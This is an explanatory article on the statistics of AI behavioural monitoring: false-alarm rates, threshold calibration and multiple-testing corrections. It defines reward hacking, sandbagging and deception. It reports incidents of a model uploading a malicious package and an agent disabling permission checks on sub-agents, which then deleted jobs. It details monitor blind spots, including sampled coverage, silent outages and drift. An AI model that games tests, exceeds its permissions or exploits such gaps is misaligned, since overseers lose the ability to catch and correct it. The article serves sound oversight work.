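# Statistical design of AI monitoring across several behavioural metrics at once

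## What behavioural monitoring measures and how alarms go wrong

Behavioural monitoring means checking an AI system in use for behaviour that its developer did not intend. Each check covers a transcript, which is the record of one run of the system, including the request it received, the text it wrote and the actions it took. Many AI systems are now agents that write and execute code, send messages and operate other programs with little supervision, so a single transcript can be very long. A large AI company produces tens of millions of transcripts a week. Software does nearly all of the checking, and people do the rest.

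The statistical problem is to decide when the software should raise an alarm, estimate how many alarms will be false, and choose which ones a person should review. This is harder than testing for a single common event because developers monitor many behaviours at once, and most of them are rare.

### The behaviours and the monitors

The forum post *Rogue AI agents and the call for white box monitoring* defines four of the usual monitoring targets. Deception means misleading others to achieve a goal. Reward hacking means gaming the objective instead of doing the task. For example, a coding agent might rewrite the tests that its program was supposed to pass. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming or hiding a capability. Evaluation awareness means recognising that one is being tested. Developers track it, although it isn't misconduct in itself, because a system that recognises a test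 may behave better there than elsewhere.

Unauthorised action is the easiest monitoring target to picture. The *Agentic AI addendum*, guidance from the Australian government's Digital Transformation Agency, uses the example of an agent that has no permission to delete emails, audit logs or datasets. Monitoring this agent means checking that it stays within its permissions.

To track a behaviour, a developer needs a score for each transcript and a rate over a period. The score comes from a monitor, which is commonly a language model with written instructions to judge how suspicious the transcript looks. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs two such monitors on its staff's use of AI. According to a security blogger's commentary on the company's risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), one reads only what the agent wrote and the other also reads the prompt. A developer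 can also train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to tell bad transcripts from clean ones. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal computations instead of its text. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI's layered system begins with classifiers that inspect this internal activity.

Much behavioural monitoring happens after the agent has acted. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organisation GovAI, calls this offline monitoring. Monitors flag transcripts of the agent's actions, and people then review the flagged transcripts and decide how to respond. An offline alarm can limit further harm but cannot prevent the action that triggered it.

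### Why people read so little

The best public figures come from Anthropic's own disclosures, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) brings together. The company's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and people review about 50. This implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people review at most one in a million. The 50 are far from a random sample, because a second automated stage filters out likely false alarms before human review, so reviewers mostly see transcripts that both stages flagged.

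Hiring more readers would do little to change this. If each transcript took ten minutes to read, a million would take more than 4,000 people a full working week, and agents already produce more work than the available staff could read. Pistillo and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure of 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour in its research organisation.

### One transcript or a trend

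Monitoring can raise two kinds of alarm, which are easy to confuse. A transcript alarm flags a particular transcript because its score has crossed a threshold. A rate alarm signals that a behaviour has become more common than it was at baseline.

Anthropic used transcript alarms to search for models that had reached the open internet. The company had told models in a set of cybersecurity tests that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration connected them to the real internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a two-stage sweep that flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. The search established four incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. The purpose of such a search is to determine whether a specific run took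 a specific action. If it did, the company can notify the people affected and repair the test.

A rate alarm concerns how often a behaviour occurs across many runs. The Biggish's *Anthropic finds AI assistants distort reality in 1-in-1,300 conversations, rates climbing* summarises a study of 1.5 million Claude conversations. The most common severe pattern, in which the AI generates false information that the user believes, appeared in about 1 conversation in 1,300. A pattern in which users carry out AI-written decisions word for word appeared in about 1 in 6,000. This is a brief second-hand account, so the figures are best taken as orders of magnitude. The rise reported in the headline is the kind of change a rate alarm is meant to detect. Confirming it requires counts from several periods, because a single conversation can't show a trend. Even then, a rise could come from a new model, a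 different mix of users or a change in the monitor.

### An invented week

Suppose a company collects 1,000,000 transcripts a week and tracks 20 behaviours, each with its own monitor. Each behaviour occurs in 1 transcript in 10,000. Each monitor catches 80% of the transcripts that contain its behaviour and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The company can carry out 500 human reviews a week.

These numbers are illustrative and describe no real company, but they are plausible. *MALT* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, tested monitors on labelled agent transcripts, and the best ones caught 80% to 90% of cases while wrongly flagging 5% of clean transcripts. The invented monitors are somewhat better, since they catch 80% while wrongly flagging 1%. The assumed frequency of 1 in 10,000 is lower than either rate in the conversation study but far higher than a handful of incidents in 481 million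 transcripts.

For one behaviour, the week on average looks like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Behaviour present | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Behaviour absent | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,079 | 989,921 | 1,000,000 |

Four terms describe the table:

- The **base rate** is the share of all transcripts that contain the behaviour: 100 out of 1,000,000, or 0.01%.
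- **Recall** is the share of transcripts containing the behaviour that the monitor flags: 80 out of 100, or 80%.
- The **false positive rate** is the share of clean transcripts that the monitor flags: 9,999 out of 999,900, or 1%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged transcripts that contain the behaviour: 80 out of 10,079, or about 0.8%.

A reviewer who opened flagged transcripts at random would go through about 126 of them for each real case. More than 99% of these alarms are false, although people often take a 1% false positive rate to mean that 99% of alarms are real. The rate is the share of clean transcripts that are flagged, and there are so many clean transcripts that 1% of them far outnumbers the 80 true flags.

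Precision therefore depends on the setting as well as the monitor. On a test set of 1,000 transcripts, half of which contain the behaviour, the same monitor will flag 400 bad ones and 5 clean ones, for a precision of almost 99%. This matters when reading published scores. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that benchmark makers choose how common the behaviour is and set it far above any rate in deployment.

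In live traffic, nobody would know that the top row of the table totals 100, because the 20 missed cases look like everything else the monitor didn't flag. According to GovAI, OpenAI and Anthropic work around this by constructing transcripts of harmful actions and counting how many their monitors flag. The resulting figure is reliable only if the constructed transcripts resemble real cases. It can also overstate how well the whole process works, because Anthropic reports how often monitors flag the transcripts, but a later filter may discard some of the flagged ones before any person sees them.

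### Chance, significance and correlation

In the invented week, one monitor raises about 10,079 flags when nothing has changed. If transcripts are independent, chance typically moves that count by about 100 in either direction. If the number of transcripts showing the behaviour doubles from 100 to 200, the expected count rises to 10,158, an increase of only 79, which is smaller than the typical chance variation.

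A **p-value** is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if nothing had changed. For a count of 10,158 it is about 0.21, so roughly one ordinary week in five would produce a count at least that high. People often mistake the p-value for the probability that nothing has changed. The **significance level** is the cut-off that the analyst picks in advance, commonly 0.05. A p-value at or below it raises the alarm, so the level is also the probability of a false alarm from one such test in an uneventful week. At a level of 0.05, the count of 10,158 would not raise the alarm, even though one behaviour had doubled that week.

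**Correlation** measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. Monitors for different behaviours are often correlated. An agent that cheats on a task and then hides it in its summary may set off both the cheating monitor and the deception monitor. Those two flags carry less information than two unrelated ones would.

### Failures that the table leaves out

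The table assumes that every transcript passes through a working monitor. In real systems some transcripts do not, and some of the worst failures on record are of this kind.

Sampling is one reason monitors miss incidents. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists a category of internal traffic of which one monitor reads 0.2%. All of the cyber incidents that led the company to raise its rating of misalignment risk occurred in that category. A monitor that reads 0.2% of the traffic, with 80% recall on that portion, would catch about 1 case in 625.

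Other activity is not monitored at all. In an incident described in the same commentary, an Anthropic employee, whose AI use the company neither logged nor monitored, gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. People found out only because of the deletion. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to check this against.

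A monitor can also stop running without raising an alarm. Between May 2025 and April 2026, the classifiers that block biological-weapons misuse did not run on the traffic of Anthropic's human feedback contractors, about 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* traces the gap to one setting, which switched off both the blocking and the logging of flags. A log with no flags looks the same whether the traffic is clean or the monitor is off. Anthropic later ran a classifier over the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

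Then there is delay. One of the four internet incidents took place in January 2026, and Anthropic did not discover it until August.

### Four design questions

Even with full coverage and working monitors, the company in the example must decide how high to set each monitor's threshold, since a stricter one cuts false flags but misses more real cases. It runs 20 monitors, and for rate alarms it repeats 20 tests every week, so it needs a rule for how the number of tests should change the standard of evidence for each. Several monitors may react to the same transcript, so the company must also combine their overlapping signals into one decision. Finally, the monitors together raise about 200,000 flags a week against 500 human reviews, so the company must choose which behaviours and transcripts to review.

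## Setting a threshold when misbehaviour is rare

When a behaviour occurs in 1 transcript in 10,000, the other 9,999 can each trigger a false alarm, so loosening the threshold slightly can add far more false alarms than correct detections.

### Precision at a low base rate

Bayes' rule gives a monitor's precision from its recall r, its false positive rate f and the base rate π. Of all transcripts, the monitor correctly flags a share πr and wrongly flags a share (1 − π)f, so

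precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

For the monitors in the invented week this comes to 0.8%, as in the table above. Dividing the true flags by the false ones makes it easier to see which quantity matters:

true flags / false flags = π/(1 − π) × r/f

The factor π/(1 − π) is 1/9,999. Better recall can offset little of this because recall cannot exceed 100%. A monitor that caught every case but still flagged 1% of clean transcripts would raise precision only from 0.8% to 1.0%. For half of the flags to be real at 80% recall, r/f has to reach 9,999. This requires a false positive rate of about 0.008%, or 80 false flags a week instead of the company's current 9,999. For 90% precision, the rate would have to be about 0.0009%.

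The classic statement of this argument, from computer security, is *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000). It describes a small installation that logs a million audit records a day, about 20 of which belong to intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If detection fell to 70% at the same false alarm rate, 58% of alarms would still be real, so a large drop in recall lowers precision only a little.

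Axelsson also saw that alarms can be few enough to handle but too unreliable to be useful. If the installation groups its records into 100,000 events a day, a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 produces about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of all alarms are real. Axelsson expected the security officer to stop taking the alarms seriously. The evidence came from studies of plant control in places such as power stations and paper mills, because nobody had tested this with intrusion alarms.

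The same arithmetic applies to AI monitors. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for catching rogue agents, reports a language-model monitor with 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false positive rate. The test set has a rogue rate of 8.1%, which the paper treats as realistic, and at that rate 60% of the monitor's alarms are real. If the rate were 1 in 10,000, 0.17% of the same monitor's alarms would be real, or one in almost 600.

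### What an overall ranking score leaves out

Researchers usually summarise a monitor by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1.

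A monitor with an AUROC of 0.99 can still rank many clean transcripts above a bad one. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that AUROC equals one minus the average false positive rate over thresholds placed at the scores of the bad cases. An AUROC of 0.99 therefore means that, on average, 1% of the clean transcripts rank above a bad one, which is about 10,000 transcripts in the invented week.

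The company also cares about only a tiny part of the curve. Suppose two monitors have identical curves except at false positive rates below 0.008%, where one catches 80% of cases and the other catches none. Their AUROCs differ by less than 0.0001, so both would be reported as 0.990. In practice, Gao (2026) describes in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* an activation probe with an AUROC of 0.92 that caught none of 38 cases at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms.

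AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so rarity cannot inflate it. Many papers recommend the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) because of class imbalance, but McDermott and colleagues show that this reasoning is wrong. The two measures differ in how they weigh mistakes. AUROC counts every false positive equally, while AUPRC gives more weight to those with high scores. That weighting suits a company that can read only its highest-scoring transcripts, but AUPRC can also favour improvements in groups where the behaviour is already more common. Recall at the false positive rate the company can handle is a more direct figure to ask for.

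### Choosing a threshold by cost

One way to pick a threshold is to put a price on each kind of error. The expected cost per transcript is

C_miss × π × (miss rate) + C_false × (1 − π) × (false positive rate)

where C_miss is the cost of a missed case and C_false the cost of a false flag. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the rule that minimises such a cost. If a transcript has probability p of containing the behaviour, flagging it costs (1 − p)C_false on average and ignoring it costs pC_miss. The company should therefore flag it whenever

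p ≥ C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

*Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, works through a case in which a false positive is four times as bad as a miss, which puts the threshold at a probability of 0.8. For AI misconduct, a miss is usually worse than a false flag. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the company should flag any transcript with more than about a 0.1% chance of containing the behaviour. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though the payment is probably legitimate.

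An equivalent form uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a score is with the behaviour present than with it absent. *Out of a hundred trials, how many errors does your speaker verifier make?* (2021) says that a voice recognition system should accept the signal when this ratio exceeds C_false(1 − π)/(C_missπ). One of the invented monitors flags 80% of bad transcripts and 1% of clean ones, so its flags have a likelihood ratio of 80. Reading them is worthwhile only if a miss costs at least 125 times as much as a false flag (the odds against the behaviour, 9,999, divided by 80). If a wasted review costs 50 dollars, a missed case has to cost at least about 6,250 dollars.

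Elkan warns against measuring the costs of different outcomes from different baselines, and finds this mistake in the cost table of a well-known credit data set. The mistake is also easy to make in monitoring. Reviewing a true flag takes as long as reviewing a false one, so review time should be counted for both. When monitoring happens after the event, some of the harm has already occurred, so the cost of a miss should include only the harm that a flag would have prevented.

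The rule also requires calibrated probabilities. Developers often train classifiers on sets in which half the examples are bad, and such a classifier's output is far too high for live traffic, where bad cases are rare. Elkan's correction multiplies the classifier's odds by the new base-rate odds and divides by the old ones. For example, an output of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1 in the balanced set. If 1 in 10,000 live transcripts is bad, the odds become 99 to 9,999, a probability of about 1%. The correction assumes that only the proportion of bad cases has changed, so that bad transcripts in training look like bad transcripts in deployment, which is a strong assumption when the training cases are staged.

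The bigger weakness is that the formula depends on the base rate π, which nobody knows. If the estimate of π is wrong by a factor of ten, the likelihood-ratio threshold shifts by a factor of about ten.

### Guarantees from clean transcripts

A company can avoid estimating the base rate by controlling the false positive rate alone. This requires the monitor's scores on a calibration set of clean transcripts, which are plentiful. The simplest method is to pick a threshold that flags, say, 1% of the calibration set, but that threshold will often flag more than 1% of clean transcripts in deployment, because the highest scores in any one sample depend heavily on luck. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated this method on 1,000 data sets with a 5% target. The true false positive rate exceeded 5%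 in about half of them.

Conformal risk control adds a small correction and comes with a theorem, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, proved for a wide class of errors. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply it to monitors that score how safe an output is and raise an alarm when the score falls below a threshold λ. They choose the largest λ for which

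n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε

Here n is the number of clean calibration transcripts, R(λ) is the share of them that λ flags, and ε is the target. For a monitor that raises the alarm on high suspicion scores, the same condition gives the lowest acceptable threshold. If the threshold flags k of the n transcripts, the left side is (k + 1)/(n + 1). With 999 clean transcripts and a 1% target, the company can accept up to nine flags.

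The extra 1 stands for the next transcript. Suppose that it and the n calibration transcripts are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. If a threshold flags at most a share ε of all n + 1 transcripts, the next one has at most an ε chance of being flagged. The company hasn't seen that transcript yet, so the rule counts it as flagged, which is the worst case.

The proof also requires that making the threshold more cautious never increases the error. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition the error can come arbitrarily close to its worst possible value. The false positive rate satisfies the condition, but precision, the share of alarms that are real, does not, because a stricter threshold can remove true flags faster than false ones. Precision is what a company's reviewers would most like to know, but the method cannot directly guarantee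 that, for example, half of their alarms will be real.

The theorem bounds the average false positive rate over all the calibration sets that the company might have drawn. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) points out that the bound may not hold for a particular set, so a measured error rate above the target does not contradict the theorem. In the example with 999 transcripts, the true rate averages 1% over repeated calibrations but exceeds 1% in about 46% of them. The correction doesn't change the threshold at that sample size, since the obvious method would also have allowed nine flags.

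Tong and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee. They rank the n clean scores from lowest to highest, place the threshold at the k-th, and calculate the chance that the true false positive rate exceeds the target α. That can happen only if at least k of the n scores fall below the level that separates the top share α of all clean transcripts from the rest. Each score does so with probability 1 − α, so the chance is at most

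v(k) = Σ C(n, j) (1 − α)^j α^(n − j), summed from j = k to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The company takes the smallest k for which v(k) is no more than a tolerance δ, commonly 5%. With 999 clean transcripts and a 1% target, this allows only four scores above the threshold, where conformal risk control allows nine. In return, the true rate stays within the target for at least 95% of calibration sets. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes the remaining risk as that of choosing a bad calibration set.

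Schirmer and colleagues recommend the high-confidence version when a single violation has serious consequences and calibration data are plentiful. For a queue of human reviews, controlling the average may be enough. Expected false flags add up across monitors, so if each of 20 monitors meets its target on average, the total does too. An unlucky threshold on one monitor may be offset by a lucky one on another. When a monitor automatically shuts down a customer's agent, luck on other monitors doesn't make up for a bad threshold, so the stronger guarantee is worth the lost recall.

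One calibration set can also serve several levels of response. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) gives each new item a p-value, (1 + the number of clean calibration scores at least as high as the item's)/(n + 1). In its email-screening design, emails above 0.10 pass without review, those between 0.01 and 0.10 go to an analyst, those between 0.005 and 0.01 go to a specialist, and those at or below 0.005 are blocked. On average, no more than 1% of legitimate emails are sent to the specialist or blocked. When malicious emails are rare, an email with a p-value of 0.005 will usually be harmless, because the p-value is not the probability that the email is legitimate.

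### The smallest usable calibration set

The strictest threshold that ranked scores can supply is the highest clean score, with k = n. The formula for v(k) then shrinks to (1 − α)^n, the chance that all n clean transcripts happen to miss the top share α. For this to be no more than δ, the company needs

n ≥ log(δ) / log(1 − α)

At 95% confidence, a 5% target requires 59 independent clean cases and a 10% target requires 29. The number required is roughly 3/α, where α is the target, so halving the target about doubles it.

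In the invented week, the company can review 500 transcripts. If it allows at most that many false flags, split evenly over 20 metrics, each monitor may raise 25 among 999,900 clean transcripts. That is a false positive rate of 0.0025%, for which the formula requires about 120,000 clean transcripts. Conformal risk control requires 39,999, because 1/(n + 1) must not exceed the target rate. If the company used only 10,000, it could flag only scores above the highest of them, but the expected false positive rate would be 0.01%, four times the target.

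The number of clean transcripts needed also depends on the choice of statistical bound. In *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) develop the high-confidence approach for general errors and trace it to the tolerance regions of 1940s statistics. For yes-or-no errors, they advise the exact binomial calculation. Hoeffding's inequality, the simplest bound they present, would require about 2.4 billion clean transcripts for the 0.0025% target.

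The threshold depends only on the highest clean score, so people don't have to confirm that every transcript is clean, which would take more than four and a half years for even 120,000 transcripts at 500 reviews a week. Instead, the company can draw 125,000 transcripts at random, let the monitor score them, and have a person read from the highest score down until reaching a clean one. The sample contains about 12 bad transcripts for each behaviour, so the reader should need at most about 13 reviews per monitor. If the company skipped this reading and treated the whole sample as clean, the threshold would lie above the scores of all 12 bad transcripts, and a future bad one would exceed it only about 8% of the time.

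It is important to draw the calibration set at random. Bista and colleagues note that confirmed-clean examples often come from items that a system cleared automatically or that analysts had already reviewed, and that each source introduces a bias. Automatically cleared transcripts have unusually low scores, so calibrating on them sets the threshold too low. Using old false alarms, which have unusually high scores, sets it too high.

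A monitor that gives only a few distinct scores can make a low false-alarm target impossible to meet. When Bista and colleagues asked two language models for the probability that an email was malicious, Claude Sonnet 4 used only 11 distinct values and GPT-4o only 10. If a monitor gives its top score to 0.5% of clean transcripts, it can only meet a target of 0.0025% by flagging nothing. Rescaling the scores does not help, because tied scores stay tied. Breaking ties at random would meet the target, but the same transcript might then raise an alarm on one run and pass on the next. Averaging several runs is more promising. Three runs of GPT-4o with some randomness gave 105 distinct values, compared with 33 from a single run.

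All of this controls false alarms but does not guarantee recall. If recall somehow stayed at 80%, a 0.0025% false positive rate would give a precision of 76%, and the 20 monitors would raise 1,600 true flags a week, more than people could review. If recall fell to 10%, precision would be 29% and the company would miss 90 of every 100 cases. The same formula can give a lower bound on recall. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses no more than 20% of cases, a company needs to test it on 14 independent cases, and the monitor must catch them all. Finding 14 by random reading would take about 140,000 reviews, so developers construct them instead.

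### Steps, transcripts and tasks

A false positive rate always refers to some unit, and a mismatch between units can ruin a well-calibrated threshold. Many monitors score each step of an agent's work as it happens and raise an alarm if any step crosses the threshold. If each clean step has probability p of a false alarm and the steps are independent, a clean task of n steps has probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

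of raising at least one. Gao calculates that a 5% rate per step becomes 22.6% over five steps, 40.1% over ten and 64.2% over twenty. To keep the rate for a ten-step task at 5%, each step would need a rate of about 0.5%.

Steps of one task are rarely independent. An agent that runs a security scan, for example, may look suspicious at every step for the same harmless reason. Without independence, the task's false-alarm rate can lie anywhere between the per-step rate p and np, where n is the number of steps, and more step-level data won't show where in that range it falls. It is better to calibrate the threshold on the unit that reviewers examine. Schirmer and colleagues count a false alarm when any step of a safe output crosses the threshold, which means ranking each transcript by its most suspicious step. A threshold set this way accounts for any correlation between steps.

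This change of unit also affects the size of the calibration set. Six clean tasks with ten steps each provide 60 scores but only six independent units, far short of the required 59. Even a transcript may be too small a unit. If a system retries a failed task ten times and a person investigates the task as a whole, a false alarm on any attempt uses up a review. Gao argues that developers must declare the unit in advance because different choices give different error rates for the same monitor.

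A longer transcript has more chances to produce a high score, so a threshold calibrated on 20-step tasks will raise more false alarms when agents start running 200-step tasks.

### When the traffic changes

Both the conformal and the ranked-score guarantees assume that future clean transcripts resemble the calibration set. If they don't, Bista and colleagues state that the false positive rate can rise by as much as the total variation distance between the old and new clean traffic. This distance is the largest difference, over all sets of transcripts, between the probability that an old clean transcript falls in the set and the probability that a new one does. A distance of 0.1% is harmless when the target is 5% but a serious problem when the target is 0.0025%. If 1 clean transcript in 1,000 comes from a new kind of customer and the monitor flags all of those, it raises about 1,025 false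 flags a week instead of the 25 the company planned for.

A threshold calibrated in one setting sometimes misses its error target in another. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) calibrated a threshold on arithmetic problems with a 5% error target, and the error on a set of school word problems was 14.8%. When the word problems were used for calibration and the arithmetic problems for testing, the error was 5.1%. On Gao's agent tasks, thresholds intended for 10% false alarms produced 18.7% to 20%. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) had better results with safeguards for agents' tool calls. It calibrated them on three sets of tools and tested them on a fourth, and violations stayed within the 2% limit in all 24 conditions. Those safeguards used separate thresholds for different parts of a tool call. A method that controlled only the total error met the limit in 12 of the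 24 conditions, which suggests that finer calibration can transfer better to new settings.

Changes to the AI model can also invalidate a monitor, especially an activation probe. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small open models, updated the models and tested the probes unchanged. Compressing the models' numbers to save memory rarely harmed the probes. Fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of tests. Across all updates, median recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by 3 to 12 percentage points, depending on the behaviour. The information the probes used was usually still in the model's activations but had moved. Realigning the new model's activations with the old ones repaired all 111 damaged probes in Duan's repair test without any new labels.

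Bista and colleagues propose that after any change to the monitor, the developer freeze the new version, collect fresh clean data, score them and recompute the threshold before deployment. Other methods handle gradual drift by continually adjusting the threshold, making it stricter after an error and looser otherwise. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), a fixed threshold failed to meet its target under drift in 15 of 25 set-ups, compared with 1 of 25 for a continually adjusted threshold. Continual adjustment requires labels to identify errors. Reviews of flagged transcripts can identify false alarms, but nobody routinely reads the unflagged transcripts that would reveal missed misbehaviour.

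Some signs of change can be detected without labelled data. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) used a classifier that lists every label it cannot rule out. The list should be empty at most 10% of the time on familiar data, but it was empty for at least 96% of inputs from other sources. The nearest equivalent for a yes-or-no monitor is its flag rate. That rate can rise for several reasons, so someone has to read a sample of the flags to find the cause.

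When no threshold can meet the target, a careful method abstains. Gao had only 23 independent clean units for one set of browser tasks, too few for even a 10% target, so the method set no threshold. Gao reports this as an abstention because a monitor that never raises an alarm would otherwise appear to have a perfect false positive rate. But frequent abstention makes a monitor less useful. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, when the data changed entirely, the adaptive method met its target only in runs that withheld 75% to 100% of outputs. A monitor that abstained that often would pass most of a million transcripts to some other check, and the company in the example has only 500 human reviews available.

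## Testing many behaviours at once

A false positive rate that is tolerable for one monitor can be too high for 20 used together. In the invented week, each monitor wrongly flags 1% of clean transcripts. If the monitors err independently, the probability that none of them flags a given clean transcript is 0.99^20, or 81.8%. At least one monitor flags the other 18.2%, which is about 182,000 clean transcripts a week.

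False alarms from testing rates accumulate in the same way. Suppose the company tests each of the 20 behaviours every week for a rise above its baseline, at the 5% level. If nothing has changed and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a given week is 64.2%, the same as for Gao's task of 20 steps. Over a year in which nothing changes, the company would get an average of 20 × 0.05 × 52 = 52 false alarms.

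Drug trials have the same problem, because most measure several outcomes. The US drug regulator's guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (FDA, 2022) gives the example of an ineffective drug tested on ten independent outcomes. If each outcome has a 2.5% chance of a falsely favourable result, the chance of at least one such result is about 22%.

### Three ways to count false alarms

Let R be the number of metrics that raise an alarm in a week, and V the number of those alarms that are false. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, define three error measures for this situation:

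- The **family-wise error rate** is the probability that V is at least 1.
- The **false discovery rate** is the average of V/R, counted as 0 when there are no alarms.
- The **expected number of false alarms** is the average of V.

The right error measure depends on what happens after an alarm. If an alarm on any metric shuts a system down, one false alarm does nearly as much damage as several, so the company should limit the family-wise error rate. If each alarm opens an inquiry, the company can accept a few fruitless inquiries as long as most inquiries find something, so it should limit the false discovery rate. Xu and Ramdas (2023), in *Online multiple testing with e-values*, recommend that measure for selecting promising candidates before a more extensive follow-up. If alarms go into a review queue, the workload depends on how many false alarms arrive, so the company should plan around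 their expected number.

In a week when nothing has changed, every alarm is false, so V/R, the proportion of alarms that are false, is 1 whenever there is any alarm. The false discovery rate then equals the family-wise error rate. The two rates differ once some behaviours have really become more common. For example, a week with four true alarms and one false one counts as 1 towards the family-wise error rate but only 0.2 towards the false discovery rate.

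A 5% limit on either rate applies to one week's results. Over 52 weeks with no real change in behaviour, an average of 2.6 weeks would still have a false alarm, and a company that keeps testing until it gets an alarm will eventually get one even if nothing has changed.

### Four correction procedures

The Bonferroni procedure divides the permitted error rate α equally among the K metrics. With 20 metrics and a limit of 5%, a metric raises an alarm if its p-value is at most 0.05/20 = 0.0025. Each unchanged metric then has at most a 0.25% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of one or more false alarms is at most 20 × 0.25% = 5%.

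The Holm procedure starts with the same cut-off but relaxes it after each alarm, so it raises every alarm that Bonferroni does and sometimes more. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with α/20, the next with α/19 and so on, and stops at the first one above its cut-off. Only the metrics before that point raise alarms. The 5% limit still holds. If m metrics are unchanged, all m are still on the list when the first false alarm occurs, so the cut-off is then at most α/m. The chance that any of their m p-values falls that low is at most α.

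The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate. As Wang and Ramdas (2020) describe it in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, the analyst sorts the p-values as before, compares the k-th smallest with kα/K, and finds the largest k that meets its cut-off. The metrics with the k smallest p-values all raise alarms, even if some of those p-values exceed their own cut-offs. A rough calculation shows why this works. Among 20 unchanged metrics, an average of 0.2 would have a p-value of 0.01 or less. If four metrics have p-values that low, the expected 0.2 false alarms are 5% of the four.

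The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure follows the same steps as the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure after dividing α by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K. For K = 20 metrics, that sum is about 3.6.

Suppose that one week's 20 tests give p-values of 0.0004, 0.003, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.04, and that the other 15 exceed 0.10. At the 5% level the cut-offs are:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg | Benjamini-Yekutieli |
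|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0007 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.0025 | 0.0026 | 0.0050 | 0.0014 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.0025 | 0.0028 | 0.0075 | 0.0021 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.0025 | 0.0029 | 0.0100 | 0.0028 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.0025 | 0.0031 | 0.0125 | 0.0035 |
| Alarms | | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Benjamini-Hochberg flags four behaviours, while each of the other procedures flags one. The three extra alarms come from the metrics' combined evidence. If nothing had changed and the tests were independent, the chance of four or more p-values at or below 0.01 would be about 1 in 23,000.

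This pooling can make a false alarm about a serious behaviour more likely. Suppose the company added ten metrics that were certain to raise true alarms. The cut-off for the next smallest p-value would then be 11 × 0.05/30, or about 0.018, compared with 0.0025 for a single alarm among the original 20 metrics. The false discovery rate would stay within 5% because the ten true alarms would reduce the share of alarms that are false. But the looser cut-off is a reason not to let this procedure trigger a shutdown.

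Benjamini-Hochberg also works on individual transcripts, where it limits the false discovery rate, the average share of flags that are false. Conformal risk control cannot limit this rate directly. The company could use the p-values that Bista and colleagues compute from clean calibration scores. If it wants to flag 80 of a million transcripts with the false discovery rate limited to 50%, the 80th smallest p-value must be at most 80 × 0.5/1,000,000, or 0.00004. A calibration set can produce a p-value that small only if it has at least 24,999 clean transcripts.

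### What correlation changes

Correlation between metrics changes the timing of false alarms but not their expected number. Twenty weekly tests at the 5% level produce an average of 52 false alarms in a year with no real changes, however the metrics are related. If all 20 metrics always moved together, the alarms would come 20 at a time, in two or three weeks of the year. At the opposite extreme, exactly one metric would raise a false alarm every week. As with the steps of a task, the 64.2% chance of at least one false alarm in a week therefore depends on independence, and the true chance can be anywhere from 5% to 100%.

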